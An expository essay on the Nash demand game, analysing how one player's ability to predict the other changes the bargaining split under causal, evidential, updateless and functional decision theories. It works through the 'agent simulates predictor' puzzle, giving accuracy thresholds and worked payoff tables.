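# Predictive accuracy and bargaining outcomes in the Nash demand game

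## The demand game and what it means to predict in it

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining in which two players divide a fixed sum without being able to negotiate. The players simultaneously name the shares they want. If the shares add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what they named; otherwise, both get nothing. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) introduced the game, and economists, philosophers and evolutionary theorists have kept using it because it reduces bargaining to a single conflict in which both players want a deal but each wants the larger part of it.

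Being able to predict the other player's demand can be a handicap in the Nash demand game, even though it seems like an advantage. If a player knows that their opponent will predict their demand and adapt to it, they can demand a large share, and the predictor then does best to take the small remainder. How often this happens depends on what each player knows and which of them can still adjust their demand.

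### Nash's purpose

Economists before Nash, including Francis Edgeworth and John Hicks, regarded a deal between one buyer and one seller as indeterminate. Serrano (2004) explains why in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*. Self-interested parties reject any deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, and sensible parties reject any deal that wastes part of the gain, but a wide range of deals usually remains. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash listed axioms, or properties that a reasonable division should have, such as treating identically placed players identically. He proved that only one rule satisfies them all, which is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over no deal.

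The demand game gave Nash a second way to derive the division he had derived from axioms. Nash (1950) had already described both methods in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a RAND Corporation paper whose title he reused in 1953. In the second method, he treated the steps of a negotiation as moves in a game and asked what would happen if each player pursued their own interest. If the axioms and the game give the same division, each supports the other. Economists call this line of research the Nash program.

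The game needs someone outside it to hold players to their demands. In a passage that Serrano quotes, Nash asked for "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Without the umpire, two players whose demands clash would start talking again.

### Twelve equilibria in ten dollars

Two players are dividing ten dollars, and each demands a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. Suppose one demands 7 and the other demands 3. If the first player switched to 8, the demands would add up to 11 and both would get nothing. Switching to 6 would give up a dollar that the other player wouldn't receive. Likewise, the second player would get nothing by demanding 4 and a dollar less by demanding 2. Neither can gain by changing only their own demand, so this pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium.

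The same argument works for all eleven pairs that add up to exactly ten, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. There is a twelfth equilibrium, in which both players write 10 and get nothing. Neither can do better by changing only their own number, because the other player's 10 leaves nothing to claim.

Players may also randomise. For example, each might write 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7. Writing 3 always earns 3 dollars. Writing 7 earns 7 dollars only when the other player writes 3, so it earns 7 × 3/7 = 3 dollars on average. Every other number earns less on average, so this is also an equilibrium. It is wasteful because both players write 7 and get nothing in 16 cases out of 49, about a third of the time. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, notes that the game has a continuum of such wasteful equilibria as well as the efficient ones.

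So the rules leave open who gets more. The best response to any demand $d$ below 10 is $10-d$, so a player who expects the other to demand 7 should demand 3. Crawford writes that the demand game is "no help in choosing among" the efficient splits. He sees the underlying problem as one of coordination, in which the outcome depends mostly on the players' beliefs about each other. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who observes that each side would usually rather concede than lose the deal, and knows that the other would too. Either could therefore have done better by insisting, but only with some reason to expect the other to give way.

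Nash knew about the surplus of solutions. In a passage that Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, reproduce, he wrote that the game will generally have "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points", and he proposed to choose among them by blurring the rules slightly. Serrano presents the idea as uncertainty about the sum. Let the players name fractions of a dollar, and let neither know exactly how much money there is. If $F$ is the probability that the sum turns out smaller than the two demands together, and $u_i$ measures what money is worth to player $i$, that player expects

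$$u_i(x_i)\,[1-F(x_1+x_2)].$$

A slightly higher demand now gives a player slightly more if the deal goes through, but makes the deal slightly less likely. Each player raises their demand until the two effects balance, which happens where $u_i(x_i)/u_i'(x_i) = (1-F)/f$, with $f$ the density of the uncertain sum. The right-hand side is the same for both players. If each player's utility equals the dollars they receive, the left-hand side is $x_i$, so their demands must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, each demand approaches 5 dollars.

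R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa granted that Nash's mathematics was sound but added, "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel go further. They prove that every efficient split giving both players something passes a stability test like Nash's, provided that the blurring carries a suitable weight for each player, and they conclude that the even split is special only in being even. But if one reads their uneven blurring as uncertainty about whether the demands are compatible, the two players must hold different probabilities for the same event. The split is then uneven because the blurring is uneven. Since the rules of the game don't supply this unevenness, it has to come from some difference between the players, and a difference in what they know is an obvious candidate.

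### Three things a bargainer can know

Economists call it "information asymmetry" when one side knows something the other does not. In the demand game, the term covers three kinds of asymmetry that work very differently.

A player can know the stakes, meaning the size of the sum and what a given share is worth to the other player. In 1950, Nash assumed that both bargainers know this fully and are equally skilled at bargaining. Alvin Roth and his collaborators relaxed the first assumption in a series of studies that Crawford describes. They had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a chance at a prize, typically 5 dollars for one person and 20 dollars for the other. The experimenters varied who knew the other's prize.

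A player can know all the stakes and still not know what the other will write. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a game that has only one equilibrium. Both players know all the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know that both know it. Yet even if the player choosing the row is sure that the other will play their part of the equilibrium, that player has a second option with the same payoff, and these assumptions don't rule it out. Guaranteeing the equilibrium requires the further assumption that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point. The ten-dollar game has twelve equilibria even without counting those that involve randomising, so knowing the payoffs and that both players are rational is even less help in predicting what the other will write.

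A player can also know the other's demand, the number on the slip. A player who knows that the number is 7 can work out that the best response is 3 without a theory of the person who wrote it.

Last, a player can know the other's decision procedure, the rule that leads from the other's beliefs and circumstances to a number. Suppose an opponent writes 9 when they expect the player to give way and 5 when they do not. A player who knows this rule and what the opponent currently expects can work out the number. If it is 9, the player can also tell that a reputation for stubbornness would have led the opponent to write 5, which they could not learn just by peeking at the slip.

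### How a simulator differs from a second mover

A simulator is a player who can predict the other's demand before choosing their own, typically by knowing the other's procedure and running it. Predictive accuracy is the probability $p$ that the prediction is right. A simulator with $p = 1$ is in a different situation from a player who moves second and sees the first demand, although the best response is the same in both cases.

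The second player can see the first player's slip, which the umpire will not let anyone change, and can only take what is left or ruin the deal. A first mover who understands this writes 9, because the second player would rather have one dollar than nothing. If the second player would settle for nothing when nothing is left, the first mover writes 10. This is close to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. As Crawford explains, the standard solution to that game gives the proposer everything.

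Unlike a second mover, a simulator can complete its prediction and seal its own demand in an envelope before the other player writes anything. The other player then can't affect the sealed demand by writing 9, whereas a first mover who writes 9 causes the reply of 1. The 9 may still be excellent evidence that the envelope contains a 1, because an accurate simulator would have foreseen it, but the player has to decide whether this evidence is a reason to write 9. Game theorists solve the second mover's game by reasoning backwards from the last move, but that method gives no guidance here.

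A second mover sees only the number the other player wrote, but a simulator can also run that player's procedure on situations that never arise, for instance to find out what they would write if they believed the simulator always writes 5. Unlike someone reading a slip, a simulator can be wrong, but the problem remains when prediction is imperfect. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe programmers who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether an artificial agent will cooperate with them, and argue that even at that accuracy the agent must take account of the link between its choice and their forecast.

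### When knowing more can hurt

For a person deciding alone, free information is never bad in expectation. Whatever they would have done without it they can still do with it, by ignoring what they learned. In symbols, if $s$ is the information and $a$ the act,

$$E\big[\max_a E[u(a)\mid s]\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E[u(a)].$$

Someone guesses whether a face-down card is red or black, each equally likely, and wins 6 dollars if they are right. They win 3 dollars on average, or 6 if they can look at the card first.

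In the two-person version, Ann guesses the colour aloud and then Bob guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 dollars, whether or not it is right. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 dollars and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Bob can copy Ann for a sure 2 dollars or contradict her for an even chance at 6, which averages 3. So he contradicts her, and each of them expects 3 dollars.

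Suppose instead that Ann has looked at the card and Bob knows it. Ann has no reason to mislead him. If he copies her guess, she gets 2 dollars whether or not it is true, and if he contradicts her, she is paid only if she told the truth. Bob can therefore trust her guess, and he copies it. Each gets 2 dollars, and Ann is a dollar worse off for having looked at the card, even though looking was free.

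Ann can't solve the problem by ignoring what she knows, as a lone decision-maker could. If she forgets the colour and guesses at random, Bob still thinks that she knows it, so he still copies her and she still gets 2 dollars. She would do better if Bob saw her decline to look. Had she looked without his knowing, he would have contradicted her as before and she would have collected 6 dollars every time. Knowing the colour is therefore worth 3 dollars to Ann if Bob is unaware that she knows it, and costs her a dollar if he is aware.

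The inequality above does not apply to her because it assumes that everything outside the decision is fixed. Bob changes his guess, whereas a card stays the same colour whoever looks at it. The other player's choice can also change in the ten-dollar game. A player who secretly learns that the other has written 7 can only gain, since 3 dollars is better than a collision. But if the other player knows in advance that their number will leak, they may not write 7.

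### Acts, news and policies

How a player responds to being predicted, or to having predicted someone, depends on how they evaluate their options. Philosophers have proposed several rules for evaluating options, and these agree in most ordinary decisions.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, such as the contents of an envelope that is already sealed. Soares and Fallenstein describe how to make this precise by drawing a graph of what causes what, cutting the arrows that lead into the agent's act, setting the act directly, and tracing its effects.

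Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking that act and on everything else the agent knows. An act can therefore score well because it is correlated with good outcomes, even if it does not cause them.

In policy selection, an agent chooses a whole rule from observations to actions, whereas an agent using CDT or EDT as usually applied chooses an action after each observation. For a simulator in the ten-dollar game, a policy is a list of eleven demands, one for each number it might predict, so there are $11^{11}$ possible policies, or about 285 billion. The yielding policy is to demand whatever the predicted demand leaves over. The firm policy is to demand 5 whatever the prediction, even when both players then get nothing.

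An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) adopts the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and treats that policy as taking effect wherever someone runs or predicts the agent's algorithm.

Soares and Fallenstein give two versions of a story in which the decision theories disagree. In one, an automated trading agent faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher who has read the agent's code, and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends a letter asking for 100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. The letter explains all this. An agent following EDT pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying means that there is no scandal and a loss of 100 million, while refusing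 means a loss of 150 million. An agent following CDT refuses, because the scandal has either happened or not and the payment cannot change that. As a policy chosen before any letter arrives, paying has an expected cost of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or 100.2 million, while refusing has an expected cost of 0.6 million, so UDT agrees with CDT in this version.

In the other version, the researcher has a computer virus that will cost the agent at least 150 million unless it sends her 100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is live, CDT and EDT both favour paying, because paying loses less than refusing. An updateless agent refuses, so the researcher never releases the virus against it. Many decision theorists would resist drawing a general lesson from this. As Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge, many of them think it rational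 to betray even an exact copy of oneself when one cannot causally affect the copy's choice, and an agent does lose more by refusing once the virus is live. The disagreement is over whether to judge the choice from the agent's position after the virus is released or from its position before the researcher made her forecast.

The virus case also shows how UDT differs from policy selection alone. Suppose the researcher copied the agent's code last week and has made her forecast, but has not yet acted. An agent that selects a policy today based on its causal effects treats that forecast as fixed, so it rates paying above refusing if there is any chance that the virus is coming. A UDT agent treats the forecast as another run of its own reasoning, and refuses no matter when she copied the code.

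## A human who writes 9 against a perfect simulator

Soares and Fallenstein describe a ten-dollar game between a human and an artificial agent that follows UDT and can fully simulate the human. The human does not know how UDT works, but has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, and the agent does so.

Soares and Fallenstein find it "unsatisfactory that increased predictive power can harm an agent", and they compare the human to a first mover. They present the example as a problem for proof-based UDT, a formal version of the theory that chooses by searching for mathematical proofs. But any simulator that best-responds to an accurate prediction would also write 1, whatever theory it follows.

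### Where the puzzle comes from

Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Vladimir Slepnev and cite a May 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, "Example decision theory problem: 'Agent simulates predictor'". The demand game does not appear in that post, which is about a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010. LessWrong contributors have separately discussed a ten-dollar demand game as the "stupid winner paradox".

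In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take only that box. In Drescher's version, the player has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, while the predictor has only a general understanding of how the player makes decisions. The player works out what is in the closed box, regards it as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the closed box empty. The player gets $1,000 and would have done better with a decision rule under which it predictably took only the closed box. In a comment on the later post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, Slepnev calls one of its cases very similar to his own.

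The demand game has the same structure. The player with far more computing power computes what the other will do and treats the answer as fixed, and the other player anticipates this. Unlike Drescher's predictor, which has no stake in the money, the human in the demand game collects the dollars that the simulator gives up.

### What each player has to know

The human's argument has four steps, each of which depends on a different piece of knowledge.

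1. The simulator will know the human's number before it chooses its own. The human must believe that the simulator is accurate and that it will use its ability in this game.
2. If the human writes 9, the simulator's best response is 1. To see this, the human must know the rules and know that the simulator wants as many dollars as it can get.
3. The simulator will give its best response. The human must believe that it follows the yielding policy and would not, say, write 5 on principle.
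4. Writing any number from 0 to 9 therefore earns the human exactly that number, and 9 is the largest. The human stops short of 10 because it would leave the simulator with nothing to lose by spoiling the deal.

The third step is the weak one, because the human in the story has heard only that the agent predicts well, and an accurate predictor could still refuse to take 1. The opening post of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gram_Stone, 2015), a LessWrong thread about the puzzle, restates the game "more precisely" by adding that one player has perfect predictive accuracy and the other knows it. That restatement also leaves out what the predictor does with its prediction.

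The simulator needs only the human's number. The human can choose that number without simulating anything, because one general belief, that the simulator will take whatever is left, covers every demand from 0 to 9. If the human tried to simulate the simulator instead, the simulation would have to include the simulator's own simulation of the human, and so on. Relying on the general belief avoids this regress. It also lets the simulator finish, because reasoning from a rule of thumb is easy to simulate to the end. The human doesn't need good evidence for the belief, and hearsay is enough if it happens to be true. If the belief is false and the opponent writes 5, the human's 9 earns nothing.

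### Secret and known prediction

Suppose the human believes the opponent can't predict, and writes 4 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 6 a quarter of the time. An opponent who knows these frequencies but can't predict the particular number does best by always writing 4. This earns 4 dollars every time, whereas 5 would average 3.75 because it earns nothing when the human writes 6. A secret simulator writes 6 against 4, 5 against 5 and 4 against 6, and earns 5 dollars on average. The human averages 5 dollars against either opponent, so the simulator's extra dollar comes from money the other opponent would have left unclaimed.

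Now suppose the human writes 9, believing that the opponent will predict this and yield. A simulator earns 1 dollar. An opponent who can't predict the human's number and doesn't know about this belief still writes 4 and earns nothing. The opponent's average earnings in the four cases are as follows.

| | Human believes the opponent cannot predict | Human believes the opponent predicts and yields |
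|---|---|---|
| **Opponent cannot predict** | $4 | $0 |
| **Opponent can predict** | $5 | $1 |

Being able to predict earns the opponent an extra dollar, whatever the human believes. The human's belief that the opponent predicts and yields costs the opponent 4 dollars, whether or not it is true. An opponent who gains both the ability and the reputation therefore drops from 4 dollars to 1, entirely because of the reputation.

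A secret ability to predict others can therefore only help, for the same reason that free information can only help a person deciding alone. A simulator that can choose what others know about it has a reason to hide its ability.

### How accurate the simulator must be

The human's plan can work even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. Suppose a simulator with predictive accuracy $p$ demands 5 whenever it is wrong, which would be natural if it detects that its simulation has failed and falls back on an even split.

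If the human writes 5, both players get 5 dollars whether or not the prediction is right. If the human writes a number $m$ above 5, a correct prediction earns the human $m$ dollars, and a mistake earns nothing because $m+5$ is more than 10. The average is $mp$, so the higher demand is better when

$$mp > 5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{5}{m}.$$

| Human's demand | Better than 5 when $p$ exceeds | Human's average at $p = 0.9$ | Simulator's average at $p = 0.9$ |
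|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | $5.40 | $3.60 |
| 7 | 0.71 | $6.30 | $2.70 |
| 8 | 0.63 | $7.20 | $1.80 |
| 9 | 0.56 | $8.10 | $0.90 |

Demands of 6, 7, 8 and 9 fail equally often, and 9 earns the most when it succeeds, so it needs the least accuracy to beat a demand of 5. A human who wants to maximise average earnings therefore never writes 6, 7 or 8. They write 5 if the simulator's accuracy is below 5/9 (about 0.56) and 9 if it is above.

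The simulator gets 5 dollars every time when its accuracy is just below the threshold, but averages only about 56 cents just above it, because the human then writes 9 and the simulator gets 1 dollar when it is right and nothing when it is wrong. Its average then rises with its accuracy, reaching 1 dollar when it is always right. A perfect simulator therefore earns less than one that is right half the time, but more than one that is right 60 per cent of the time.

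A human who dislikes risk would want a more accurate simulator before writing 9. If the human values money in proportion to its square root, for example, writing 9 is better than writing 5 only when $p\sqrt{9} > \sqrt{5}$, which requires an accuracy $p$ above about 0.75.

The threshold also depends on the simulator's fallback demand, the amount it demands when its prediction is wrong. If the fallback is 3, the human can get 7 dollars for certain, so writing 9 is better only when $p$ exceeds 7/9, or about 0.78. If the fallback is 6, the human can get only 4 dollars for certain, so writing 9 is better when $p$ exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. A higher fallback makes the human more willing to write 9 because it reduces the safe amount.

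Some simulators don't detect their wrong predictions and demand whatever amount those predictions leave. Suppose every wrong prediction is one dollar too high or one dollar too low, with equal probability. If the prediction is too high, the simulator demands one dollar too little, and the human still gets paid. If it is too low, the two demands exceed the total, and the human gets nothing. The human's chance of being paid is then $(1+p)/2$ for every demand from 1 to 9. Because a lower demand is no safer, the human should write 9 however often the simulator is wrong.

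Suppose instead that a mistaken prediction is equally likely to be any of the ten wrong numbers. Modest demands are now somewhat safer, because more of the wrong predictions lie above them. The human averages

$$m\left[p + (1-p)\,\frac{10-m}{10}\right],$$

so 9 is better than 5 once $p$ exceeds 2/7, or 0.29, and better than every other demand below it once $p$ exceeds 0.41.

In all these calculations, $p$ has to be the simulator's accuracy for the demand the human is considering, because its overall accuracy can be misleading. If 95 people in 100 write 5, a machine that always predicts 5 is right 95 per cent of the time, but it never predicts a 9, so anyone who writes 9 against it gets nothing.

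### The same puzzle with three dollars

Gram_Stone shrinks the game so that the players divide 3 dollars by each writing a whole number from 0 to 3. Writing 0 earns nothing, and writing 3 earns something only if the other player writes 0, so these two numbers hardly matter. The payoffs for the remaining choices, 1 and 2, are as follows, with player A's first.

| | B writes 1 | B writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
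| **A writes 1** | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| **A writes 2** | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

Player B is the simulator. A reasons that B will write 2 if A writes 1, and 1 if A writes 2, so A writes 2. B predicts this and writes 1.

Gram_Stone calls writing 1 "cooperating" and writing 2 "defecting", as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Other contributors to the thread object to the comparison. In the three-dollar game, a player who is certain that the other will write 2 should write 1, so defecting is not always better. They suggest that Chicken, in which two drivers head for a collision, is a closer match.

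In the smaller game, if A writes 1, A gets 1 dollar whatever B does. If A writes 2, A gets 2 dollars when B predicts correctly and nothing when B is wrong. Gram_Stone defines $p$ as the probability that B predicts a 2 given that A writes 2, which is the probability needed to compare the two choices. Writing 2 averages $2p$ dollars, so it is better than writing 1 when $p$ is greater than one half.

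The threshold of one half is also the accuracy of a coin toss, so A writes 2 whenever B is known to predict better than chance. B earns $1+p$ on average if A writes 1 and $p$ if A writes 2, so B's average earnings drop from about 1.50 dollars to about 50 cents as B's accuracy passes one half. Above the threshold, A earns twice as much as B on average, which is why Gram_Stone expects A to earn more if the two play repeatedly.

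### Is it only commitment?

One commenter in the thread sees nothing new in the puzzle, arguing that a credible commitment is powerful in any negotiation and that a player who shows their number and then leaves the room gets the same result without a perfect predictor. Another participant largely agrees, saying that predictability lets a player visibly rule out some of their own options, which Schelling had shown to be valuable, and that the human's reasoning has the same effect as a binding commitment. A third replies that the human has only made a move, without binding themselves to anything.

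The comparison with commitment holds for the payoffs, but the human needs to do less than someone who commits. A bargainer who wants to commit must find a way to be bound and to let the other side know. The simulator makes both steps unnecessary by running the human's reasoning to its end.

The comparison also fails if the simulator seals its number before the human writes, because the human's 9 is then evidence that the simulator wrote 1 but doesn't cause it to. A human who follows EDT still writes 9. For a human who follows CDT, the best choice depends on what they expect to write. If they expect to write 9, they will think the sealed number is 1, which makes 9 the best response, but if they expect to write 5, they will think it is 5, which makes 5 the best response. A causal reasoner can therefore settle on an even split against the same simulator. The accuracy thresholds above also assume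 that the human either writes before the simulator predicts or treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction.

### Is the human predicting too?

Another commenter points out that the human correctly predicts that the simulator will demand 1. On this view, both players are predictors, and the human wins because the simulator can only react. The commenter proposes testing this by making the simulator's choices partly random and seeing whether 9 is still the best demand.

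Gram_Stone answers that the human can't predict opponents in general, and knows only that this opponent is accurate. Against a poor predictor, the human would have no idea what number the opponent would write. Gram_Stone adds that reasoning abstractly about how a program must work is different from running it. The commenter asks why that should matter if both methods give the right answer. Slepnev replies that one can make the distinction mathematically precise, and refers to his 2011 post.

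The commenter is right that both players end up knowing the other's number. But the simulator takes the human's number as given, while the human knows how the simulator will respond to any number, so only the human can use what they know to choose among outcomes. A player who had only seen that the other player wrote 1 would also write 9, but could not have caused the 1.

In the proposed test, suppose that the simulator always predicts correctly but writes 5 regardless of its prediction with probability $r$, and yields otherwise. Writing 9 then earns the human $9(1-r)$ on average, which is more than the 5 from writing 5 as long as $r$ is below 4/9. Above that, the human does better by writing 5. This is the earlier accuracy threshold with $r$ in place of $1-p$, because an opposing 5 leaves the human with nothing whether it is a blunder or a deliberate refusal.

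### Would a rock do as well?

Another commenter says that stupidity can be an advantage, since a rock resting on the accelerator will beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Someone replies that the rock's advantage is having nothing to lose, and that a thing without preferences can't win. If the rock counts as winning, this person says, then gravity beats everyone who decides not to jump off a roof. The original commenter answers that a human driver who panics or reacts slowly has preferences and can still benefit in the same way.

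In the ten-dollar game, the equivalent of the rock is a slip of paper with a 9 printed on it. Against a simulator that yields, the slip does as well as the human, so the human's intelligence adds nothing in that match. But Gram_Stone notes that the player in the puzzle makes the high demand only against opponents who predict well enough. Suppose that half of all opponents are perfect simulators who yield and the other half always write 5. The printed 9 averages 4.50 dollars, less than a printed 5 would earn. A human who can tell the two kinds of opponent apart writes 9 against the first and 5 against the second, and averages 7 dollars.

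A human also can't easily profit by becoming more like the rock. The commenter who introduced the rock admits that making oneself dumber on purpose runs into the same difficulties as any other attempt to commit in advance.

### Has the simulator lost anything?

The simulator accepts the dollar because doing so leaves it a dollar richer, and one contributor therefore denies that it loses at all. But Soares and Fallenstein complain that predictive power harms the player who has it, and assessing that complaint requires comparing the dollar with what the same player would have earned without a reputation for predicting.

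The rules of the game don't determine what the simulator would have received without its reputation. If the human and an ordinary opponent would both have written 5, the reputation costs the simulator 4 dollars. If they would instead have randomised between 3 and 7 in the wasteful equilibrium, each would have averaged 3 dollars, so the reputation costs the simulator 2 dollars. If the human came from a place where people in their position always write 9 and everyone else knows to write 1, the simulator would have received 1 dollar anyway, so its reputation costs it nothing.

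## How the simulator's decision theory changes the split

A human who writes 9 is betting that the simulator will respond to its prediction by writing 1. Suppose the human always writes 9, the simulator always predicts this, and only the simulator's way of choosing varies. The simulator writes 1 under CDT, EDT and the formal version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein apply to the game. A simulator that writes 5 even when it predicts 9 has to choose in some other way. Whether it earns more depends on how many humans would write something other than 9 if they knew it would do this.

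### CDT and EDT once the 9 is known

A simulator that follows CDT treats the human's 9 as fixed, because nothing it writes can cause the human to write a different number. It therefore writes 1, which earns a dollar. Writing 0 earns nothing, and so does writing any number from 2 to 10, because the two demands would then total more than 10.

A simulator that follows EDT picks the number with the highest expected payoff, given everything it knows and the fact that it picked that number. If it is already certain that the human wrote 9, its own choice is no further evidence about the human's number. Its choice could be evidence if it were uncertain, for example if humans tend to find out in advance how firm a simulator is. Since it is certain that the human wrote 9 even if it writes 5 itself, it faces the same payoffs as under CDT and also writes 1.

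The two theories can lead to different demands when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the simulator is 90 per cent sure that the human wrote 9 and thinks that otherwise the human wrote 5. Under CDT, writing 5 is worth 5 × 0.1, or 50 cents, so the simulator writes 1 and takes the dollar. EDT instead uses the probability that the human wrote 5 given that the simulator writes 5. If simulators that write 5 mostly meet humans who expected them to, that probability could be well above 10 per cent. Once it passes 20 per cent, writing 5 has a higher expected payoff under EDT than writing 1.

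EDT also has trouble evaluating acts that the simulator is certain it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent that knows itself well enough gives those acts zero probability, which leaves probabilities conditional on them undefined. Adding a little randomness makes these probabilities defined, but they may be irrelevant. If the simulator would write 5 only when a cosmic ray had struck its hardware, then writing 5 would be evidence of a damaged circuit, and the simulator would learn nothing about how humans treat firm opponents.

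### How proof-based UDT arrives at 1

UDT counts every place where the agent's algorithm is run or predicted, but this idea is hard to formalize. Soares and Fallenstein first consider a graph that shows which events depend on the agent's algorithm, but no one knows how to build such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world. The graph would have to show every copy of the algorithm, including copies in other programming languages, and every program that resembles it.

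Proof-based UDT gets around this by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs output. It takes two programs as inputs. $E()$ describes the environment and computes the outcome, and $A()$ is the agent's own program and computes a policy. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take the possible outcomes one at a time, from best to worst.
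2. For each outcome $o$, take the available policies one at a time.
3. For each policy $\pi$, check whether Peano arithmetic proves the statement $A()=\pi \to E()=o$, meaning "if the agent's program outputs this policy, the outcome is $o$".
4. If it does, output that policy and stop.
5. If no combination of outcome and policy passes the check, output the first policy in alphabetical order.

In the ten-dollar game, the outcomes are the simulator's possible earnings, from 10 dollars down to 0, and the policies are the numbers it can write. The environment program contains the rules of the game and the human's reasoning. That reasoning is short and ends in a 9, so Peano arithmetic can prove that the human writes 9 by tracing each step of the reasoning. The proof doesn't involve the simulator's output, so the human still writes 9 whichever policy the simulator considers.

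The search first looks for a proof that writing some number earns 10 dollars, and finds none. If it found one, the agent would write that number and, since Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, earn 10 dollars, which is impossible when the opponent writes 9. The same argument rules out every amount from 9 dollars down to 2. At 1 dollar, the search finds a proof that writing 1 earns 1 dollar, so the agent writes 1.

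Choosing a whole list of responses doesn't help the simulator. If it treats its prediction as an observation, its policy is a list of eleven demands, one for each possible prediction. About 26 billion lists ($11^{10}$) respond to a predicted 9 with a 1. Each of these provably earns a dollar against this human, and every other list, including the firm policy, provably earns nothing.

The virus case provides a contrast in the variant where the researcher has already copied the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein run their procedure on it with three outcomes: losing nothing, losing 100 million dollars and losing 150 million. The search starts with losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because a researcher who foresees payment releases the virus. It does find a proof for refusing, because the researcher's copy of the agent also refuses and she never releases the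 virus, so the agent refuses. The environment program in this case contains a run of the agent's own program, so a different policy leads to a different forecast. The human in the demand game never runs the simulator's program, so there is no such connection to prove.

A small change to the human's reasoning reverses the result. Suppose the human knows the simulator's policy and writes whatever number earns the most against it, but would spoil the deal if the policy left them nothing. The environment program now refers to the agent's program. Peano arithmetic can prove that if the simulator writes 9 regardless of its prediction, the human writes 1 and the simulator earns 9 dollars. The simulator therefore earns 9 dollars using the same decision procedure that earned it 1 dollar against the earlier human.

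Soares and Fallenstein don't present the procedure as practical, since checking that no proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Even with an oracle, the procedure finds a good policy only if some proof guarantees a particular outcome, and such proofs are rare when chance is involved.

A further problem is that when "if" means logical implication, a false statement implies everything. For example, a slip of paper with a 5 printed on it can be treated as an agent whose program always outputs 5. Peano arithmetic proves that this program does not output 0, so it also proves that if the program outputs 0, it earns 10 dollars. When the procedure is used to find the slip's best policy, it therefore returns 0. An agent that runs the procedure on itself avoids this error, because it would act on any such proof and so make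 the proof's premise true. But Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to work out what would have happened if an algorithm had given a different output.

### Should an updateless agent hold to 5?

In an online exchange about the paper, a reader objected that UDT ought to do better. People might still know an agent that always wrote 5 as a powerful predictor, but they would also know that they couldn't bully it, so they would be less likely to write 9. An agent that chooses its policy before observing anything should see this advantage and always write 5. On this view, the human in Soares and Fallenstein's example wrongly assumes that a UDT agent will reason like a CDT agent once it has foreseen the 9.

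The reply conceded most of this. Most people share the intuition and want a decision theory that reasons as the reader described. But the definition of a proof-based UDT agent implies that it writes 1, and it is hard to write down a procedure that reasons the way people want.

The two sides may also be assuming different humans. Soares and Fallenstein describe a human who has only heard that UDT predicts well, yet they also credit this human with "correct abstract reasoning" about the algorithm. If the human relies on hearsay and would write 9 against any famous predictor, a firm simulator gets nothing, and the best a simulator can do is take the dollar. If the human instead reasons correctly from what the algorithm actually does, they would have written 5 against a firm one.

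*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a way to describe this difference. Under this theory, a close relative of UDT, an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The paper contrasts a reliable predictor's forecast with an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Both are correlated with the agent's choice. The predictor has built an accurate model of the agent, so the forecast depends on what the agent's procedure outputs, just as two calculators working on the same sum depend on the same arithmetic. The lesion contains no model of the agent, so refraining from smoking doesn't affect it.

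A human who has studied the simulator's program resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem, while one who writes 9 on hearsay is closer to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. How firm the simulator should be therefore depends on the mix of humans it expects to meet.

### When firmness pays

Suppose a share $r$ of humans know the simulator's actual policy, or can work it out, and write whatever number earns them the most against it. The rest write 9 regardless.

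If the simulator follows the yielding policy, the adjusting humans also write 9, so it earns 1 dollar from everyone. If it follows the firm policy, the adjusting humans write 5 and it earns 5 dollars from each of them, but it earns nothing from the rest. Its average is $5r$, which beats 1 when

$$r > 0.2.$$

A simulator is therefore justified in holding to 5 if just one human in five adjusts, meaning they would write 5 because the simulator is firm and 9 if it were not. The number of people who have heard that it predicts well doesn't matter.

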